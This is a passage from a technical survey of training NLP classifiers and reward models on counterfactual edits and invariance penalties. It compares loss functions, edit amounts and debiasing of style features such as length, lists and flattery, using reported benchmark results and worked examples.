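When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text influences the label. Suppose a review gets many votes either because it is detailed or because it is about a book and book buyers vote readily, and book reviews tend to be positive. A predictor that uses only the amount of detail ignores sentiment, as it should. But among the reviews labelled helpful, those that aren't about books had to be detailed to get their votes, and they are more often negative. The predictor's outputs therefore vary with sentiment among helpful reviews. The right constraint here is that outputs be independent of sentiment across all reviews, because requiring independence within each label would penalise a good model.

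The one exception is when the text influences the label but the association with *z* is purely spurious and comes only from how the dataset's creators selected examples. In that case, the right constraint is again independence within each label.

To apply a constraint, the team adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty measures the distance between the distributions of the model's outputs for different values of *z*, either across all texts or separately for each label. Matching distributions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because a change of genre could raise the scores of some reviews and lower those of others while leaving the distributions the same.

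The team tested the penalties with BERT on Amazon clothing reviews. In one experiment, they replaced common words such as "the" with altered versions that carried information about the rating. The rating shapes the text here, so the penalty within each label should be the right one. With that penalty, the share of predictions that changed when the team swapped the altered words fell to 1.4%. With the overall penalty, it fell no lower than 2.8%, and accuracy dropped.

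They then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones in natural reviews, using two tasks where sentiment should not matter. One was to predict whether the product had a clothing tag, where the product type shapes the text, and the other was to predict the review's helpfulness. The overall penalty made the clothing model more sensitive to the swaps. Without a penalty, accuracy fell as the association between sentiment and the label moved away from its training level, and on helpfulness it dropped below chance. With the right penalty, models were slightly less accurate at the training level but lost less accuracy at other levels.

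NLI workers received the label before they wrote the hypothesis, so the penalty within each label should work there too. On MultiNLI, the team used the presence of a negation word as *z* and measured accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst. The penalty within each label greatly improved this accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the overall penalty did not improve accuracy on the worst combination.

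The theory also guarantees that the invariant predictor that does best on the training domain is the best invariant predictor on a new domain, provided that the causal structure and the frequency of each label stay the same and only the spurious association changes. When the text causes the label, this guarantee needs further assumptions, including that the association is purely spurious. An invariant predictor may still do worse than one that isn't invariant, because it has to ignore everything *z* influences, even what is useful in every domain. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more helpful review.

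A model should not be fully invariant to features such as negation, which Joshi and colleagues think are more common in language tasks than purely spurious features. A model that never changed its answer when someone removed a "not" would get many NLI pairs wrong. The penalty worked on MultiNLI, probably because it reduces reliance on the shortcut without making the model fully invariant.

Training on edited examples may also fail to make a model invariant if the editor has to guess the context of a text and always chooses the most likely one. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) prove this in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* and describe a language task where the model does not become robust. Editors who reverse the opinion in a review are in a similar position, since they have to imagine what the same person would have written and know that person only from the text.

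### How far the explanations fit together

In all of this work, a model uses a spurious feature because it helps predict the training labels. After complete edits, the feature no longer helps. When the label shapes the text, complete edits also remove the conflict between the two penalties. If both labels are equally common in every genre, an invariant predictor's outputs are independent of genre both overall and within each label.

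Researchers disagree mainly about the words that editors leave unchanged. Kaushik and colleagues treat them as spurious, while Joshi and He expect some to be causal. The SVM did better on Amazon and Yelp when random words replaced the unchanged ones, which favours the first view for film reviews. BERT did worse, which is compatible with the second. Fan and colleagues propose that sentiment has relatively few causal features, so that an edit covers most of them, while NLI has many. This would explain why human edits helped with sentiment but not with NLI. But their proposal is an intuition rather than a count of features, and the low overlap between two editors' changes suggests that there are many ways to change a film review's sentiment too.

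Later experiments mostly support the emphasis on variety. Dixit and colleagues found that GPT-3's edits helped on HANS only when they drew on retrieved sentences. Howard and colleagues made much larger edits to film-review sentences, which should leave fewer causal features untouched. These edits helped as much as human edits on Amazon but less on Twitter, so larger edits still need to change the right things. Fan and colleagues changed the training objective so that models would also use unedited causal features, and report improvements of 1.0% to 5.9% on other sources. *PairCFR* (2024) also changes the objective. Such gains are consistent with the diagnosis but don't prove it, because an added constraint can help for other reasons.

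None of these explanations easily accounts for the 3.6-point gain on SST-2 that Dixit and colleagues got by adding human edits to the full IMDb training set. Edits were only 6% of that training set, so in the linear model an unedited spurious feature would keep 87% of its association with the label. The edits must have helped mainly in some other way, perhaps by giving the classifier examples of constructions such as "supposed to be fantastic" that are rare in ordinary reviews. The linear models leave this out, because in them an edit only changes the values of features that the model can already measure.

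## Choosing the training objective, the amount and the variety of edits

The simplest way to train on counterfactual edits is to shuffle them in with the seed examples and train as usual. The model then treats a seed and its edit as unrelated texts, and the loss doesn't depend on which words differ between them. Several teams have changed the loss to use this difference.

### Losses that compare a seed with its edit

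Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, compare the edit with the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input would alter the output fastest. They represent both texts as vectors. If *x* is the seed and *x*′ the edit, then *x*′ − *x* is the change that should flip the label. With *g* as the gradient at *x* towards the edit's label,

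gradient loss = 1 − *g* · (*x*′ − *x*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*x*′ − *x*‖)

total loss = label loss + λ × gradient loss.

The gradient loss is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Computing it takes two extra backward passes through the network per batch.

The toy classifier from the first section shows what this adds. Its gradient equals its weights, which are −1 for "dull", +1 for "gripping", −2 for "horror" and +2 for "romantic". Counting only these four words, the edit from a dull horror film to a gripping one is the vector (−1, +1, 0, 0), and the gradient loss is 1 − 2/√20, or 0.55. With the genre weights cut to −0.5 and +0.5, the classifier labels all three versions of the review correctly, but the gradient loss is still 0.11 and reaches zero only when the genre words have no weight.

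The same loss also penalises weight on any causal word that the editor left unchanged, a fault Joshi and He found in ordinary training on edits. A neural network is less constrained than a weighted sum, because its gradient can differ from one text to the next.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on the edits from the CAD dataset, using small networks that average word vectors. Switching from plain augmentation to the method raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.6% on Amazon reviews, from 63.1% to 65.4% on Twitter and from 87.4% to 88.8% on Yelp. Each test set had 2,000 texts, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points.

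A control experiment replaced the real pairs with random ones. The sentiment model fell to chance accuracy on film reviews, but this is a weak test because the penalty's weight, λ, was 20, and such a heavy penalty towards random directions would ruin any model. In NLI, λ was only 0.01. Accuracy on MultiNLI was 42.4% with plain augmentation, 46.8% with gradient supervision and 45.7% with random pairs, so random pairs produced three quarters of the gain. A model trained without any edits scored 46.0%.

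*PairCFR* uses a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those of texts with different labels. For a text *i*,

contrastive loss = − average over *p* of log [ e^(*s*(*i*,*p*)/τ) / ( e^(*s*(*i*,*p*)/τ) + Σₙ e^(*s*(*i*,*n*)/τ) ) ]

total loss = λ × contrastive loss + (1 − λ) × label loss.

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of two representations, *p* runs over texts in the batch with the same label as *i*, *n* runs over those with a different label, and τ controls how strongly the loss separates texts with different labels. Each seed shares a batch with its edits, so *n* runs over them too. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a seed has similarity 0.8 to a text with the same label, 0.9 to its own edit and 0.2 to an unrelated text with another label. The contrastive loss is 0.93. If training lowers the seed's similarity with its edit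 from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.51.

To separate the edit from the seed, the model has to use the changed words. The unrelated texts differ from the seed in many other ways, so separating them also rewards the model for using words that the editors didn't change. The balance between these two effects depends on the batch size. Accuracy first rose with larger batches, then levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because the unrelated texts outnumbered the edits.

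*PairCFR* also retested gradient supervision and Fan and colleagues' objective on pre-trained models, using the same number of training examples for every row of the table below. The sentiment columns average results on four natural test sets (Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and SST-2), and the NLI columns average results on the two halves of MultiNLI.

| Training data and loss | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, RoBERTa | MultiNLI, BERT | MultiNLI, RoBERTa |
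|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 85.4 | 87.1 | 58.4 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary examples and back-translations, contrastive loss | 85.8 | 89.3 | 58.2 | 71.5 |
| Edits, plain augmentation | 86.3 | 87.6 | 59.7 | 70.6 |
| Edits, gradient supervision | 86.6 | 88.1 | 61.2 | 71.4 |
| Edits, objective of Fan and colleagues | 86.3 | 89.0 | 60.1 | 70.8 |
| Edits, *PairCFR* | 87.7 | 89.9 | 61.4 | 72.0 |

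The contrastive loss beat plain augmentation by 1.3 to 2.3 points in every column. But the second row shows results for a contrastive loss without counterfactual edits, and with RoBERTa these were within about half a point of the best result on both tasks. Most of the improvement for RoBERTa, the stronger model, therefore comes from the loss rather than the edits. Gradient supervision improved on plain augmentation in all four columns, but with T5 it lowered average sentiment accuracy from 88.1% to 86.2%.

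An ablation tested the contrastive loss separately from putting a seed and its edits in the same batch. For BERT on sentiment, batching them together added 0.3 points without the loss, the loss alone added 0.8, and combining the two added 1.3. For T5 on NLI, batching them together without the loss lowered accuracy by about a point, so batching this way is safer only with the contrastive loss.

*CREST* combines generating edits with selecting rationales, the words on which a model bases its prediction. Its classifier first selects a limited share of the words and then sees only those. A selector of the same type chooses which words to blank when the program writes an edit, and T5 fills the gaps. The training loss is

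total loss = loss on seed + α × loss on edit + λ × ( ‖*z* − *z*\*‖² + ‖*z̃* − *z̃*\*‖² ),

where *z* and *z̃* mark the words that the classifier selects in the seed and the edit, *z*\* marks the words that the generator blanked, and *z̃*\* marks the words that it inserted. The last term teaches the classifier to base both predictions on the words that differ.

This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points on four sentiment datasets from other sources, compared with plain augmentation on the same generated edits. The standard deviation across five training runs was 0.5 to 2.4 points, so the gains may be due to chance. In NLI, the extra term didn't help on MultiNLI, and it cut accuracy on the human-edited SNLI pairs from 71.6% to 67.0%. With the term, the selected words matched human explanations slightly better on both tasks, which may matter to someone who wants explanations as well as labels.

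A model can also generate the edits during training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks*, have a model write new hypotheses for the same premise to fit the other labels. They report a relative gain of 2.9% on a difficult NLI test set, which would be about 2 percentage points at an accuracy of 70%.

### How many edits to add

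*CREST* added different numbers of generated edits to 22,500 IMDb reviews. In all but the last two rows, a classifier had removed edits that seemed not to match the intended label.

| Edits added | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| 1% | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| 2% | 76.2 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 89.6 |
| 4% | 77.7 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 89.8 |
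| 8% | 76.6 | 80.2 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| 85% (every edit that passed) | 76.8 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| 100%, unfiltered | 76.7 | 80.6 | 86.4 | 89.1 |
| 8%, written by people | 76.6 | 80.7 | 86.3 | 89.1 |

Adding 4%, or about 900 edits, improved accuracy on all four datasets by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Adding 85% lowered it on three and raised it slightly on Rotten Tomatoes. The unfiltered full set is even larger, but it gave higher accuracy than the seeds alone on all four, so the drop can't be explained just by the number of edits.

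The 4% result is also less certain than it looks. Given the spread across five runs, the gains on Amazon and Yelp are about 2.4 and 3.2 standard errors, and the other two are about 1.5 or less. The 4% setting was the best of several, judged on the test sets. Doubling the edits to 8% removed nearly all of the gain, and there is no obvious reason why another 900 edits should do that.

The linear model from the previous section doesn't explain the pattern either. Under that model, an unedited feature would keep 92% of its association with the label at 4%, 8% of it at 85%, and none at 100%. The results at 85% and 100% should therefore be nearly the same.

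*CREST* attributes the recovery at 100% to a well-chosen weight α in the loss, which was 0.01 on IMDb. At that weight, 22,500 edits count for about as much as 225 ordinary reviews. A developer can therefore control the influence of the edits by tuning their weight instead of discarding them. The validation data for this tuning should come from another source. *CREST* tuned for accuracy on the original source, which doesn't necessarily favour the setting that works best elsewhere.

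### Which seeds and edits to choose

If a developer can collect only a thousand edits, one way to choose the most useful examples to edit is to prefer those near the decision boundary, where the model is unsure. One of the methods retested for *PairCFR* applies this idea to ordinary training examples. It uses a contrastive loss, and the texts it pushes away tend to be ones on which the model has low confidence. On the four sentiment datasets, it reached 86.4% with BERT and 89.5% with RoBERTa, equal to or better than plain augmentation with human edits, and it required no new text. It was unreliable on MultiNLI, where BERT scored more than 6 points lower than with ordinary training.

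Preferring edits that a model gets wrong can also raise the share of wrong labels, because a mislabelled edit looks difficult even when the model classifies it correctly. Suppose 10% of the edits are mislabelled, and a model agrees with 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the edits where the model disagrees with the label leaves 18 correctly labelled and 8 mislabelled edits from every 100, so the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 31%. The label check should therefore come first and use a different judge from the model that selects the difficult cases.

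Covering many perturbation types has better support, mainly from the experiment in which Joshi and He added types while keeping the number of examples fixed. A similar experiment for *PairCFR* is harder to interpret because the training set grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples as the number of edits per seed rose from one to four. Over that range, T5's average accuracy on five NLI test sets rose from 58.6% to 64.5%.

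The larger set beat 20,000 ordinary examples trained with the same loss, which averaged 61.2%, but about 86% of that advantage came from a single stress test about word overlap. The gains on the two halves of MultiNLI were 1.5 and 0.2 points. The result is a good reason to use varied edits against a known shortcut, but it hardly shows that they are worth more than twice as many ordinary examples on natural text.

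Some edits may be less suitable for a contrastive loss. Leaving neutral examples out of that loss raised BERT's average on the same five test sets from 53.9% to 55.6%. Contradictory pairs have something in common, but a hypothesis can be neutral in many different ways, so the model learns little from pulling all neutral pairs together.

### Training on edits with wrong labels

Some invalid edits do surprisingly little harm. More than half of the NeuroCounterfactuals checked by hand missed their intended label, yet training on them matched human edits on Amazon reviews. The linear model suggests a reason. Suppose each seed has one edit, and in a share *w* of the edits the causal feature didn't change although the recorded label did. Averaged over seeds and edits,

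association of the causal feature with the label = (1 − *w*) × its original value

association of an unedited spurious feature = 0.

An edit that leaves "dull horror film" unchanged but labels it positive still weakens the link between "horror" and a negative label, but it also weakens the link between "dull" and that label. When *w* is 0.54, the causal feature keeps 46% of its association and the genre word keeps none.

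This applies only when the failed edits don't change the text's other features. It doesn't cover edits like the one in which MiCE flipped a review's score but left the praise unchanged. A developer should therefore check what kinds of errors a sample of edits contains, as well as how many.

The most direct evidence comes from the *CREST* experiments, which compared filtered and unfiltered edits. According to a separate classifier, filtering raised the share of sentiment edits with the intended label from 75.8% to 86.4%. If the filter kept 85% of the edits, only about one in six of the rejected edits had the intended label. Restoring the rejected edits still raised accuracy by more than a point on three of the four outside datasets. In NLI, filtering raised the share with the intended label from 75.5% to 96.4% but made no consistent difference to accuracy.

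The low weight on edits may explain why the faulty ones did no harm, though not why they helped. Alternatively, the filter may have removed useful edits along with the faulty ones, because it used the word selector's classifier.

Pair-based losses are probably more sensitive to editing errors than plain augmentation, because they use the difference between the paired texts as a training signal. If an edit changes only the genre, gradient supervision turns the model's gradient towards genre words. The failure with random sentiment pairs is an extreme case of this. Teney and colleagues and *PairCFR* both used human edits in their text experiments, so their gains may not carry over to generated edits.

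### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. It usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt in which an annotator preferred one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, if *r* is the score,

P(*A*₁ preferred to *A*₂) = σ( *r*(*A*₁) − *r*(*A*₂) ), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

If annotators tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model will learn to write longer answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists extra paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text among other style features that can raise a score. It proposes correcting for them when the reward model assigns scores, while other teams edit the training answers.

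In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user and vagueness. To test a reward model, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that both answers had traces of GPT-4o's style. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, four reward models disagreed with most of the judges in 39.4% of cases.

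The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. To counteract such patterns, the team took pairs in which neither answer had a feature such as a list, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the models to keep preferring the chosen answer.

Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. With 100 pairs per feature, the two increases could be chance, but a real effect is plausible because the added feature always appears in the losing answer. The model can therefore learn that lists are bad,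 even though people often like them.

The number of added pairs determines how much the correlation between a feature and winning changes. If *n* training pairs differ in the feature and the answer with the feature wins a share *q* of them, then adding *n*(2*q* − 1) pairs in which it loses removes the correlation. For 200 pairs and *q* = 0.655, that is 62 new pairs. Adding more creates the opposite correlation. Even exact balance may be too much if people really prefer the feature, so the target share should be based on the human judgements.

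These training pairs have a second artefact. GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answers, so traces of its style also predict rejection. The reported gains are differences between the models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also included ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and those pairs may account for some of the change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has the same one-sided design, but uses a trained model to discover which features to add.

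Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, edit the quality of answers instead of their style, so they don't need a list of style features. They use Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and then to improve a weak answer or worsen a strong one on a single attribute. The better version becomes the preferred one. Gemini's rewrites are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, so its style is a less reliable cue to the label.

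To make the model ignore style, they take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the correct label is a tie. If Δ is the difference between two scores, the training loss is in effect

− Σ log σ(Δ) over pairs with a preferred answer

− (λ/2) Σ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ] over ties.

For one tie with λ = 1, the second line is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2.

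The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

| Training | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Quality edits and ties | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

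The average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than with RRM in all six comparisons, which covered three base models and two types of reward model. The gains were largest for safety. Accuracy was lower than with RRM on difficult chat questions in three comparisons and on ordinary chat in five.

On a test that rewords answers without changing their meaning, the new model's accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. Most of the new model's advantage on reworded answers therefore comes from ranking answers better in general, and a small part comes from being less affected by the rewording.

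Some of the gain may also come from Gemini's knowledge, because every quality edit includes Gemini's judgement of which answer is better. When the much smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, the average was 85.2%, so about half of the advantage over RRM disappeared. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining gain as evidence for their causal method. Training on an equal number of unedited pairs that Gemini had ranked would be a stronger test.

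Quality edits without ties did worse than any version with ties. Ties that pair both answers with an unrelated question gave the best score on RewardBench, but a model can learn to give equal scores to irrelevant answers and still reward style in relevant ones. Another kind of tie avoids this by rewriting the rejected answer until its content matches the preferred one. It did best on reworded answers, but the tie label is wrong if the two answers still differ in quality. *DynaCF* (2026) is more cautious. It uses rules instead of a language model to alter surface cues while preserving the main content, and it leaves a training example at its original weight if no valid edit exists.

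### A decision procedure

The steps marked "one study" rest on a single set of experiments, so a developer should test them before relying on them.

1. Set aside natural validation data from a source that is neither the training source nor the final test. Train on the seeds alone, on a size-matched control and on plain augmentation.
2. Check the edits with a judge that didn't help to write them, and read a sample for repeated errors. Train once with the rejected edits and once without, because filtering can lower accuracy (one study).
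3. Spread the edits over as many perturbation types as the budget allows before adding more of any one type.
4. When ordinary data are plentiful, start with edits equal to about 4% of the training set, then try larger amounts and lower weights (one study).
5. If the labels are reliable, put each seed in a batch with its edits and add a contrastive loss. Train on ordinary examples with a contrastive loss too, since this may give most of the gain (one study).
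6. For a reward model, edit both preferred and rejected answers, and include ties (one study). Compare the result with human preferences separately for each style feature, because an average can hide overcorrection (one study).
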